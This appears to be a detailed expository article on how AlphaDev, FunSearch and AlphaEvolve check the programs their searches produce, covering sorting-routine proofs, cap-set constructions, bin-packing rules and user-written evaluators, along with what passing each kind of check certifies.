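Confirming a minimum requires repeating the search or finding a better argument, and the minimum depends on what counts as a program. Neri gave two counterexamples to the claim as worded. One has 14 instructions and saves space by repeating some of them in a loop. The other is the 15-instruction program for non-negative numbers, which has no loop but looks up each number's final position in a table.

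Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum for programs that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves. Their figure is 11 because they don't count the six instructions that read and write memory. They also proved that sort 4 needs 20 instructions, or 28 with memory access, after a two-week search on what they call a standard notebook. So AlphaDev failed to improve on the human sort 4 program because no shorter program exists with these instructions.

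The proof remains valid even though it leaves out ties, because a correct sorting program must also sort inputs without ties. If no 19-instruction program can do that, none can sort every input.

### VarInt: 80 inputs and no proof

AlphaDev also worked on VarInt, which decodes whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The format splits a number into groups of seven bits and puts each group in a byte, lowest group first. The extra bit at the front of each byte is 1 if another byte follows. For example, 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program removes the first bit of each byte, which leaves 0101100 and 0000010, and swaps the two groups. The result, 0000010 0101100, is 300 in binary.

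AlphaDev's decoder has 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the human benchmark, and Mankowitz and colleagues measured it running about three times as fast on single values. One of its tricks is to use a single addition instruction to clear the extra bit and record whether it was set.

The evaluator tested each decoder on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Passing is evidence that a decoder is correct, but not proof. The argument about order patterns doesn't apply because a decoder does arithmetic on individual bits. A decoder that mishandled one bit of the fourth byte would still pass unless one of the 80 inputs exposed the error.

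There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers, far too many to test on every candidate in a search. But a computer could run one finished decoder on all of them within minutes, which would show whether it works for every correctly encoded 32-bit number. Mankowitz and colleagues don't mention doing this.

### Latency as a score

For programs without branches (points where the processor may jump to a different instruction), AlphaDev could use length as a substitute for speed. Mankowitz and colleagues timed correct programs of various lengths and found correlations between length and latency of 0.98 or higher for sort 3 to sort 7. This did not hold for routines that accept lists of varying length, which need branches. The correlation was −0.02 for lists of up to four numbers and −0.68 for lists of up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. In a programming-contest problem,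 AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions against the human solution's 13, but took about 12 per cent less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

For these tasks, the evaluator had to time the programs. In each measurement, it ran a program on 10,000 random inputs and read a counter in the processor. It took 1,000 such measurements, spread across ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison. The score was the fifth percentile, the value that only 5 per cent of the measurements fall below. Mankowitz and colleagues chose such a low value because they assumed that most disturbances, such as another program interrupting, only slow a run down.

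Timing every candidate would have been too slow, so AlphaDev's neural network learned to predict latency, and the search used these predictions. The evaluator timed fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs, which would be fewer than 240 of the 12 million covered in the longest search.

On lists of up to five numbers, AlphaDev's routine scored 312,079, about 6 per cent lower than the human benchmark's 331,198. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are less than 1,300 wide, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the intervals apply only to those machines and to random inputs. The ranking could reverse on a different processor or in a program that calls the routine differently.

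### Into the LLVM library

Sorting routines for large lists split the list into smaller and smaller pieces, then sort the smallest pieces with a routine such as sort 3 or sort 5. LLVM's C++ library works this way, so faster small sorts could speed up every call to its general sort function.

Mankowitz and colleagues rewrote AlphaDev's assembly programs in C++, which made them readable and usable on different processors. But the compiler now generates the instructions, so LLVM's users don't run the exact programs that AlphaDev's evaluator tested. For sort 5, the team started from a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++. The rewritten routines still only compare and copy numbers, so running them on every order pattern would again prove them correct, provided the compiler translates them correctly.

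The code then went through LLVM's normal review. The summary given to reviewers described the routines as products of reinforcement learning and included benchmarks on Intel, ARM and AMD processors. The commit record lists Louis Dionne and Nikolas Klauser as reviewers. Klauser (2022) announced the merge on 8 April 2022 in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, 14 months before the AlphaDev paper appeared. The change also updated the library's benchmarks, a sorting test and a test of whether its algorithms make unnecessary copies of the comparison function, which AlphaDev's evaluator did not check.

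Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the new routines were up to 70 per cent faster for short sequences and about 1.7 per cent faster for those with more than 250,000 elements. The larger figure is for five elements. The smaller one is close to the ARM result for 32-bit integers, and the Mankowitz and colleagues supplement shows how much the results for 262,144 elements varied:

| Type of number | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
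|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | 0.97% faster | 1.69% faster | No significant change |
| 64-bit integers | 1.27% faster | 0.48% faster | 2.78% faster |
| Decimals (floats) | 1.22% slower | 1.55% faster | 0.80% faster |

The same benchmarks include lists with one element, which need no sorting. Yet the new code came out 7 per cent faster on Intel for 32-bit integers and 4 per cent slower on ARM, both with p-values below 0.001. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the slowdown to noise, since the times are tiny. The result shows that a small p-value doesn't rule out a quirk of the benchmark.

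Most of the large gains on short lists probably came from removing branches, a technique programmers already knew. LLVM's old routines used if-statements, and a processor loses time when it wrongly predicts which way one will go. Sort 4 is the best evidence, because AlphaDev found no shorter program for it, and the version in LLVM's source is an ordinary five-step sorting network without the swap move. In the benchmarks, that version was still 57 to 75 per cent faster than the old routine, a gain similar to those for sort 3 and sort 5.

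Other people who tried the routines had mixed results. When Justine added them to a simple quicksort, its speed fell from 275 to 255 megabytes per second. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that quicksort ran up to 1.25 times as fast with the routines on random lists of 10,000 elements, though the gain shrank on longer lists. On lists that were already sorted, one combination of AlphaDev's routines still gave a speed-up of about 1.5 times at a million elements.

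### Cheaper searches and faster programs

To test whether AlphaDev needed reinforcement learning, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced it with stochastic search, which makes random edits to a program and mostly keeps those that improve its score. They left the correctness check unchanged. The search failed to find the best sorting programs when it started from an empty program, even after going through as many as 31 trillion candidates. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 and used less computing. AlphaDev still did better on the routines with branches.

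So reinforcement learning was useful for finding these short sorts from scratch, but people already had good sorting networks to start from. But the stochastic search needed careful tuning. Ullrich and Hack tried Stoke, an existing stochastic search tool, and it couldn't find the shortest sort 3 program even when they gave it a working one.

Another group's method builds programs one instruction at a time and discards unpromising ones using rules designed for sorting. On a single computer, it found a sort 3 program in 97 milliseconds and a sort 5 program in 11 minutes. By the group's account, AlphaDev took 6 minutes and about 17 hours for the same tasks on a cluster of specialised chips.

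Ullrich and Hack also listed all 5,602 sort 3 programs with the minimum number of instructions and timed each one. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their benchmark and the slowest took 10.9. Length may predict speed well across programs of different lengths, but it can't be used to choose among these.

Neri had already shown that a longer program could be faster. A straightforward C++ version of sort 3, which compiles to 18 instructions, beat AlphaDev's 17 in every test that Neri reported, with AlphaDev's program taking 6 to 29 per cent longer. In September 2023, mimicry's *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023) reported further speed-ups of up to three times, using instructions that handle several numbers at once. Ullrich and Hack compared all of these on sort 3:

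| Program | Alone | Inside quicksort | Inside merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack's fastest | 5.8 ms | 759 ms | 1,223 ms |
| Hand-written swaps | 6.6 ms | 778 ms | 1,318 ms |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 787 ms | 1,297 ms |
| Neri | 7.1 ms | 776 ms | 1,220 ms |
| mimicry | 8.0 ms | 782 ms | 1,327 ms |

Neri's program was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside both larger sorts. Ullrich and Hack's program also had an advantage, because they chose it as the fastest of thousands on the same benchmark they report. Even so, it beat AlphaDev's by less than 4 per cent inside quicksort. For sort 4, mimicry's program was the fastest when run alone.

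None of these rivals has replaced AlphaDev's routines in LLVM. A version of the source file from 2025 or later still contains the branchless sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5, along with the swap move, as a function called "partially sorted swap". LLVM uses the three sorts for ordinary number types in plain ascending or descending order. According to LLVM's change history, maintainers simplified the surrounding code in August 2024, reverted the change in September because of a slowdown, and reapplied it in October. The simpler code was slower on small inputs, but it fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones. Maintainers also withdrew a sorting optimization separate from AlphaDev's routines from LLVM 16, after faulty comparison functions caused it to read outside the list.

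## Running a generated program and checking its output: FunSearch

FunSearch's candidates are Python functions, each of which helps to build a list of vectors. Its mathematical results are claims about these lists, so trusting the results doesn't require proving anything about the functions.

### Who writes which part

To set up a problem, people write two pieces of code. One, called "evaluate", turns a finished result into a score. The other, called "solve", is a *skeleton* that builds the result but leaves one decision open. The language model writes only the small function that makes this decision. For most of FunSearch's mathematical problems, this function is a priority function, which gives each item a number that determines how early the skeleton considers it.

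FunSearch keeps its programs in a database divided into ten separate groups called islands. To prompt the model for a new candidate, it picks an island at random and takes two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code. The prompt, which leaves out the skeleton, labels these functions version 0 and version 1 and ends with the first line of an empty version 2 for the model to complete.

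Each prompt produces four new functions, each of which goes to one of about 140 evaluators. The evaluator inserts the function into the skeleton and runs the whole program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. For the cap set problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues allowed each run 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. The evaluator rejects a function that crashes, exceeds these limits, produces an invalid result or calls one of the earlier versions from its prompt. Otherwise, it records the score, and the function joins the island its prompt came from. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five worst islands and restarts each from the best function on one of the others.

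The skeleton makes a large difference. With it, FunSearch solved one test problem in two of five runs. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues had the model write code that put all the items in order by itself, none of five runs solved that problem.

### Cap sets

A string of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, represents a point in an n-dimensional grid. Three different strings form a *line* if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of strings that contains no line. The card game SET uses the same rule for lines, with n = 4.

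Any two strings belong to exactly one line. The third string in that line repeats the digit wherever the two agree and has the missing digit wherever they differ. For example, 0112 and 0201 form a line with 0020. To check a cap set, a program therefore works out the third string for every pair and tests whether it is in the collection.

With two digits, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 possible strings, and with four digits it has 20 of 81. With eight digits, there are 6,561 possible strings.

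### Validity by construction

The skeleton for cap sets first gets a priority for every string, and then repeats two steps:

1. It adds the available string with the highest priority, using dictionary order to break ties.
2. It pairs this new string with each string already in the set, works out the third string on each line, and bars all of these from joining.

It stops when every string has either joined or been barred.

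The finished set can't contain a line, whatever the priorities are, because the skeleton bars the third string of any line once the other two have joined. A bad priority function therefore leads to a small but valid cap set. FunSearch's starting function gives every string the priority 0, so the skeleton works in dictionary order and collects the 256 eight-digit strings that contain no 2, which form a cap set.

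Here, any priority function that finishes running yields a valid set and a meaningful score, whereas a single wrong instruction in AlphaDev's search could make a candidate useless. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) call this a "hard-soft" setting, in which the model's function can be imprecise because it runs inside rigorous code. They think FunSearch is likely to be most useful for problems of this kind.

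The proof assumes that the function only returns numbers. Python would let the function do more, such as replace a library routine that the skeleton uses to exclude strings, and "evaluate" would not catch an invalid set because it only counts the strings. But once the search is over, anyone can check the finished list from scratch without relying on the skeleton.

### From 496 to 512

For eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 strings until FunSearch found one with 512. These form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and each pair requires looking up only one other string, so a laptop can check the whole set almost instantly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at about 3¹⁶⁰⁰, and only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found a set of 512.

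The order in which the strings joined revealed three types. The first 128 have no zeros, the next 256 have exactly four non-zero digits, and the last 128 have five. The priority function also compares digits in mirrored positions, which helped the researchers work out which strings of each type belong. They then wrote a short program by hand that lists the 512 strings without priorities or a greedy search. The construction resembles the Hill cap, a 112-string set that is the largest possible for strings of six digits.

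### Admissible sets and a hidden symmetry

Mathematicians care more about how quickly cap sets can grow as the strings get longer. If the largest cap set with n digits has cₙ strings, the *capacity* is the value that the nth root of cₙ approaches as n increases. Any cap set gives a lower bound, because joining every string in one cap set to every string in another produces a cap set of longer strings. Repeating this with the Hill cap shows that the capacity is at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. The new 512-string set gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, so it didn't improve the bound.

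*Admissible sets* give better bounds. An admissible set is a list of recipes for combining small cap sets into a large one. Each recipe is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, and each digit specifies which of three small cap sets to use in that position. Mathematicians choose the small sets so that three strings can never form a line if one comes from each set, or if two come from set 0 and one from set 1 or 2. Any three recipes must have a position with one of these combinations, which rules out a line between them. All recipes must also have the same number of non-zero digits, and no two recipes can have them in all the same positions.

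FunSearch found an admissible set, I(12,7), with one recipe for each way of placing seven non-zero digits in twelve positions. That makes 792 recipes and about 82 million triples to check. This set raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The previous record came from a search with SAT solvers, programs that look for solutions to large systems of yes-or-no constraints. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of such a solver for at least 50 hours each, and none found I(12,7), even with constraints that an expert had designed by hand.

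The larger improvement came after people read the program. The priority function treated positions 0, 4 and 8 alike, and did the same for three other groups of three positions, so rotating the digits within a group left a recipe's priority unchanged. To make the pattern easier to see, the researchers evolved the function further with a tiny penalty for every high-priority recipe that the skeleton rejected. They also confirmed separately that the set itself was symmetric, because the skeleton could have accepted one recipe and rejected its rotation even though their priorities were equal.

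The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets, which made the search space much smaller. FunSearch then found a set of 237,984 recipes with 24 digits each, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

Checking this set directly would mean testing more than 2 × 10¹⁵ triples. The new skeleton instead checks a much shorter list of generators, each of which expands into up to 2,187 recipes when its groups rotate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues proved by hand that a valid list of generators always expands into an admissible set, so the bound of 2.2202 depends on both this proof and the program's check.

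### Do the records still stand?

The 512-string set appears to remain the largest known for eight digits. Omar Fawzi, a FunSearch co-author, still listed the eight-digit problem as open in his June 2026 slides, *FunSearch*, and gave no larger set.

According to *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024), the mathematician Eric Naslund had broken the capacity record by August 2024, raising the bound to 2.2208. A year later, *X-evolve* (2025) described another search with a language model, which found a partial admissible set with 27-digit recipes. The paper presented the resulting bound of 2.2203 as new, although Naslund's was already higher.

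In November 2026, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) raised the bound above 2.2292 by combining a mathematical proof with a finite computer check in exact integer arithmetic. This is about 0.009 above FunSearch's bound, which had improved on the previous one by about 0.002. Lu's method allows some of the building blocks to contain lines, which admissible-set constructions forbid. FunSearch's skeleton built only admissible sets, so it couldn't have found this construction with any priority function.

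*Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that for any cap set, there is another with more digits and a better growth rate, so a lower bound from a single finite cap set can always be improved. The best upper bound on the capacity is about 2.755, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Bin packing: an average over samples

FunSearch also looked for rules for *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the rule must put each one into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room.

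The model's function scores each bin that has room, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score. Every packing is therefore valid, but the function's own score is only an average over sample lists, so it can't prove that the function is better in general.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on 20 generated lists of 120 items and used 20 longer lists to choose the best version. They then ran held-out tests on OR1 to OR4, four standard collections with between 120 and 1,000 items per list. They evolved another rule for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve that often resembles real scheduling problems. The table gives the percentage of bins used above a lower bound on the best possible packing:

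| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull (5,000 items) | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull (10,000 items) | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull (100,000 items) | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

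Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the Weibull search ten times, and every run produced a rule that beat both standard ones, so the result didn't depend on a lucky run.

In these tests, the rules also worked on new and longer lists, but the item sizes in each test came from the same distribution as in training. For OR1 to OR4, sizes ranged from 20 to 100 and each bin held 150.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains how FunSearch's OR rule can avoid wasting space. The rule uses a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units of space. Otherwise, it uses a bin that would have more than 21 units left, or opens a new one if there is none. Suppose a bin has 60 units left and an item of size 45 arrives. Best fit might put it there and leave 15 units, which no later item can use because none is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule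 saves the bin for an item that fits better.

This works only if few items are small and enough items arrive to fill the open bins. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit did better on average with fewer than 90 items.

### Other distributions

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five bin-packing rules from language-model searches and five designed by people on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, FunSearch's OR rule second and its Weibull rule last. The Weibull rule used on average 113 per cent more bins than the lower bound, compared with about 6 per cent for best fit. It was the worst of the ten even on a dataset whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

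The OR rule's second place may be weak evidence about what FunSearch discovered. Many of the datasets have bins that hold 1,000 units or more, and an item placed in such a bin usually leaves more than 21 units free. All the bins then get the same score and the skeleton picks the first, so the rule behaves much like first fit.

Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numerical constants in the rules, but this barely changed the overall results. They suggest that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help. A rule evolved for one distribution can't fairly be expected to win on all of them, but best fit performs well on nearly all of them without any training.

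A much simpler rule can match FunSearch's, even on the distributions FunSearch trained on. Herrmann and Pallez kept the idea of filling a bin tightly or leaving plenty of room, but reduced it to two adjustable thresholds. With the best thresholds for each distribution, their rule used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than FunSearch's on the uniform sizes and 0.12 per cent fewer on the Weibull sizes. Their experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that knowing in advance that best fit could be beaten probably helped.

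Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that FunSearch's bin-packing programs are easy to interpret. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. They understood the rule's behaviour only after running experiments, which revealed a threshold of about 20 that appears nowhere in the code.

They also object that FunSearch had no serious record to beat, because they found no earlier research on these distributions. This is a good reason to treat the cap set and bin packing results differently. Mathematicians had worked on cap sets for decades, so finding a cap set of size 512 was clearly an advance. A rule that beats best fit on a distribution nobody had studied could be useful, but it isn't much evidence that the problem was hard.

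### How important is the method?

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) accepted FunSearch's results but thought the excitement about them was unwarranted. He argued that the method suits only a narrow range of problems and that its mathematical results are no more impressive than those of earlier AI systems. He also stressed that he was not an expert in this area.

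Davis's main complaint is about the role of the language model, which isn't told that it is working on cap sets or how the skeleton will use its function. He points out that a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability in this set-up.

This is a fair objection to describing the language model as a mathematician, but not to the cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves say that the model probably uses little context about the problem. Still, it contributed more than random edits would have. On one admissible-set problem, the starting function produced a set 1,161 recipes short of the full size. Davis reports that the best run reduced this shortfall to 468 after 840 calls to the model, whereas random edits needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 of the full size.

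Davis was most interested in the discovery of the symmetry, and he gave 99.99 per cent of the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the cap set expert on the team. He also asked which other problems the team had tried, since the paper doesn't list them. Unreported failures would make the method less impressive, but they wouldn't invalidate its successes.

Davis's conclusion that FunSearch seemed "one of the most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics has not held up well. In his 2026 slides, Omar Fawzi describes the approach as very widely applied and credits its successor, AlphaEvolve, with helping to advance hundreds of mathematical problems.

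### What carries over to new sizes

In 2025, Ellenberg and colleagues built a new version of FunSearch that mathematicians can run without specialist hardware. They tried seven language models on the eight-digit cap set problem, with eight short runs each. The largest set found had 448 strings, even though the published program that produces 512 might have been in some models' training data. More computing didn't help much. With one model, a run with 50 times the usual budget reached 370 strings, while the best of its eight short runs reached 379.

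They also tested whether a function that FunSearch evolves for one size works for other sizes. The problem was to choose as many points as possible on a square grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. A function evolved on a 9 × 9 grid did better than random priorities on much larger grids. On a 32 × 32 grid it produced a set of 46 points, compared with a maximum of 56.

The function favoured points near the edge, which tends to help on a grid of any size. When Ellenberg and colleagues joined opposite edges of the grid so that it had no boundary, most of the advantage over random priorities disappeared. Evolving functions on several sizes at once made them generalise better on the grid without edges, but not on the ordinary grid.

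The choice of skeleton also affected the results. In one variation, the skeleton started with a full grid and removed points in order of priority until no isosceles triangles were left. The problem was mathematically the same and the sets were still valid, but the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random.

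## Evaluators written by the user: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve requires each user to write an evaluator for their own problem, so passing it can mean anything from a mathematical proof to a good result in a simulation.

The evaluator can also use far more computation than FunSearch's, which had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, but AlphaEvolve can work with thousands, so Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. An evaluator can use that time to train a neural network or run a long search.

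### What the user supplies

The user first describes the problem in ordinary language. The description can include equations, advice and whole research papers. It becomes part of the language model's prompt but has no effect on the score. If the description and the evaluator specify different goals, the search will optimize for the evaluator's.

The user also supplies a complete starting program. Special comments mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The marked code can be crude at first, with functions that just return a constant. The language model usually outputs edits that each quote a piece of the current code and give its replacement.

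The user writes an evaluation function, which runs the edited program and returns one or more numbers. Higher numbers always count as better, so a program that takes 42.5 milliseconds might score −42.5.

On 9 July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that all Google Cloud customers could use the system. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, Google's service generates the candidates, while the customer's computers run the evaluator and send back the scores. The first version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini 2.0 models, and since late October 2026 the default has been a Gemini 4 model. A better model may find better candidates, but passing the evaluator means the same thing whichever model is used.

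Google Cloud advises customers to make sure that the same code always gets the same score, and to test the evaluator on deliberately broken programs before they start. Consistent scores are hard to get for running times, which vary from run to run, yet the reference lists latency as an example of a score. InfoQ (2026) adds that the evaluator has to measure every property the user cares about, since the search may otherwise produce fast code that is subtly wrong.

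### Which checks can certify a result

AlphaEvolve first runs each candidate on a small version of the task, which catches faulty programs using little compute. The user can add stages of harder tests, and a candidate moves on only if it has done well enough in every earlier stage. The search that produced the 48-multiplication algorithm used stages like these.

Early stages exist only to save computing, so passing one certifies nothing. They can also eliminate good candidates, because a program that is poor at small sizes but excellent at large ones may be rejected before it is tested at large sizes. But an invalid result can't pass every stage if the last one includes a sound correctness check.

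An evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved the results even when they cared about only one score. They suggest this is because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples. An extra score only has to help the search, so it doesn't matter much if it measures quality poorly.

Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to define in code. AlphaEvolve lets a language model grade them, and the evaluator can add the grade to the other scores or use it to discard candidates. A wrong grade may steer the search in the wrong direction or discard a good candidate. A wrong grade is a more serious problem if the user accepts a result because of it, since other people can't rely on a language model's opinion as a check.

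### Search mode: the object is the certificate

Calling a language model takes far more computation than testing one graph or one set of points. In *search mode*, the model therefore writes programs that search for such objects. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. A single call to the model can lead to tests of millions of objects.

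Each new program starts from the best object so far and tries to improve it. Programs that search widely tend to do well early on, while those that make fine adjustments do better later. Several programs may therefore contribute to the final object, and the last might find nothing useful from scratch. This makes the search harder to understand, but the final object is still a certificate.

Georgiev and colleagues used search mode to look for points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. An earlier team had found 110 such points and suspected that 112 were possible, but many months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best set was probably close to symmetric, with most points near the edge. It found 112 points after a few days.

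To check this set, a program takes each point in turn and computes its squared distance to each of the other 111. If two of these are equal, the corresponding points form an isosceles triangle with the first. The check needs 12,432 squared distances, all of them whole numbers, so rounding can't affect the answer.

### Generalizer mode: a pass covers the sizes tested

In *generalizer mode*, the user wants a method that works at every size. Each candidate is a program that takes the size as its input and builds an object. The evaluator runs it on many sizes and averages the scores. Each object can still serve as a certificate for its own size, but the average doesn't prove that the method works at sizes the evaluator didn't try.

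Georgiev and colleagues used this mode on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. On an n × n grid, a simple arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 2025, the minimum is 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the simple arrangement.

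The evaluator counted the tiles and added a penalty for breaking the rules. The penalty was infinite if any tiles overlapped. Otherwise, each row and column added the difference between one and its number of uncovered squares, so a row with three uncovered squares added two.

The prompt was for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal on perfect squares. Some built the right tiling directly, while others happened to work without capturing the underlying principle. Georgiev and colleagues ran one of the programs on all sizes and found that it was optimal for only some of the sizes that aren't perfect squares. The best method for perfect squares differs slightly from the best general method, and the score didn't reward programs for working on other sizes.

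Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalised better when the language model was given fewer examples. They gave it the best solutions only for small n, which seemed to push it towards simpler ideas.

People can sometimes learn things from such a program that its score doesn't measure. In October 2025, five mathematicians and a DeepMind researcher used AlphaEvolve to study the network of all possible orderings of n items. They were looking for parts of the network with the largest possible d-invariant, a measure of complexity. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code, but Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when n was a power of two. The mathematicians worked out what those lines did and found that these parts of the network form hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find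 big hypercubes," Ellenberg said. Because the evaluator had scored the d-invariant, the mathematicians had to establish the hypercube pattern themselves.

### The 67 problems

AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, according to Quanta Magazine's count. It matched the record on 36 and fell short on the remaining eight.

These figures aren't a success rate for mathematics as a whole. Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems they could state as maximizing or minimizing a number, which suits AlphaEvolve. Some already had complete solutions, so AlphaEvolve could at best match them.

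AlphaEvolve's results also depended on the prompt. In one problem about small sets of points that contain many lines, AlphaEvolve found smaller sets once the prompt mentioned that they existed. Users who knew the subject well always got much better results than those who didn't. A match with a known record is therefore weaker evidence of what AlphaEvolve can do without help, although the object it found is just as valid.

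Terence Tao, who co-wrote the 67-problem study, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The study is more informative than most because it includes the failures, even on problems the team tried only briefly. The team concludes that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but would have taken people a lot of time, and that it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

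### Why a construction settles only one side

The goal in most of these problems is to find the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. As with cap sets, an example proves that a value is achievable, but not that it is the best possible.

The Ring Loading Problem, which comes from routing traffic in communication networks, illustrates the difference. It starts with a list of pairs of nonnegative numbers, u and v, where each pair adds up to at most 1. The solver chooses either v or −u from each pair. For every point where the list can be cut in two, the solver then adds up the choices before the cut and subtracts the ones after it. The aim is to keep all these totals close to zero. The open question is how far from zero the largest total must be for the worst possible list, even with the best choices.

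AlphaEvolve found a list of 15 pairs that forces at least one total to be 1.119 or more away from zero. A list of this length allows only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets of choices, so the evaluator could try them all. The result proves that the answer to the open question is at least 1.119, up from the earlier record of 1.1.

The best known upper limit is 19/14, or about 1.357. To lower it, someone would have to prove that every list, however long, has a good set of choices. AlphaEvolve could search for lists forever without proving this. The Olympiad problem also requires both a tiling and a proof that no tiling uses fewer tiles. Georgiev and colleagues describe the proof as the harder part, which AlphaEvolve can't currently handle.

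Finding a finite object can be enough to prove a general theorem if mathematicians have already proved the rest. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a search for *gadgets*, which are finite structures used in proofs about how hard a problem is. One of the problems was MAX-k-CUT, which asks how to divide the points of a network into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. Existing proofs convert a gadget into a theorem about all networks, so a better gadget immediately gives a stronger theorem.

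### Smooth and all-or-nothing scores

A yes-or-no correctness check gives little guidance to a search that hasn't yet found anything valid. Suppose the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. If the score is the number of touching pairs, two cylinders that nearly touch add no more to it than two that are far apart, so the search gets no signal that it is getting close.

Georgiev and colleagues considered that score but used a smooth one based on the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. They report that AlphaEvolve excels when it can gradually improve a smooth score and sometimes struggles otherwise. Google Cloud also advises its customers to use smooth scores, because a yes-or-no score provides too little information to guide the search.

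But a smooth score can be very good without proving anything. The Happy Ending problem asks how many points, with no three in a line, are needed to guarantee that some k of them are the corners of a convex polygon (one without dents). Mathematicians could already place 32 points without creating a convex seven-sided polygon, so doing the same with 33 would have been a new result. The evaluator counted these polygons, and AlphaEvolve got the count for 33 points down to one, but not to zero.

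A count of one doesn't improve the record, and it isn't evidence that zero is possible. AlphaEvolve also got down to one convex hexagon with 17 points, a case in which mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible.

The evaluator used its yes-or-no rules to guard against rounding errors that could have changed the count. It gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were nearly in a line.

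### Scheduling Google's data centres

Google's engineering problems can rarely be settled by checking a single object. In data centres, for example, the problem is to assign jobs to machines without leaving resources *stranded*. A machine's spare processing power is stranded when its memory runs out, because the machine can't take another job.

AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that scores each machine for a new job. Let c be the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is:

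−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, the job would take half of each, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because c is 0.5 but m is only 0.1. The first machine therefore ranks higher. Placing the job on the second would leave 2 processors and 36 gigabytes free, and much of that memory might be stranded.

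Google's scheduler removes the machines that can't run a job before the formula chooses one, so every assignment is valid. Only the quality of the assignment is uncertain, as with FunSearch's bin-packing rules.

Novikov and colleagues assessed that quality in three steps. During the search, the evaluator ran each formula in a simulator, using past records of Google's jobs and machines. They then ran a held-out test on more recent records. Finally, they introduced the formula across all of Google's data centres and found that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

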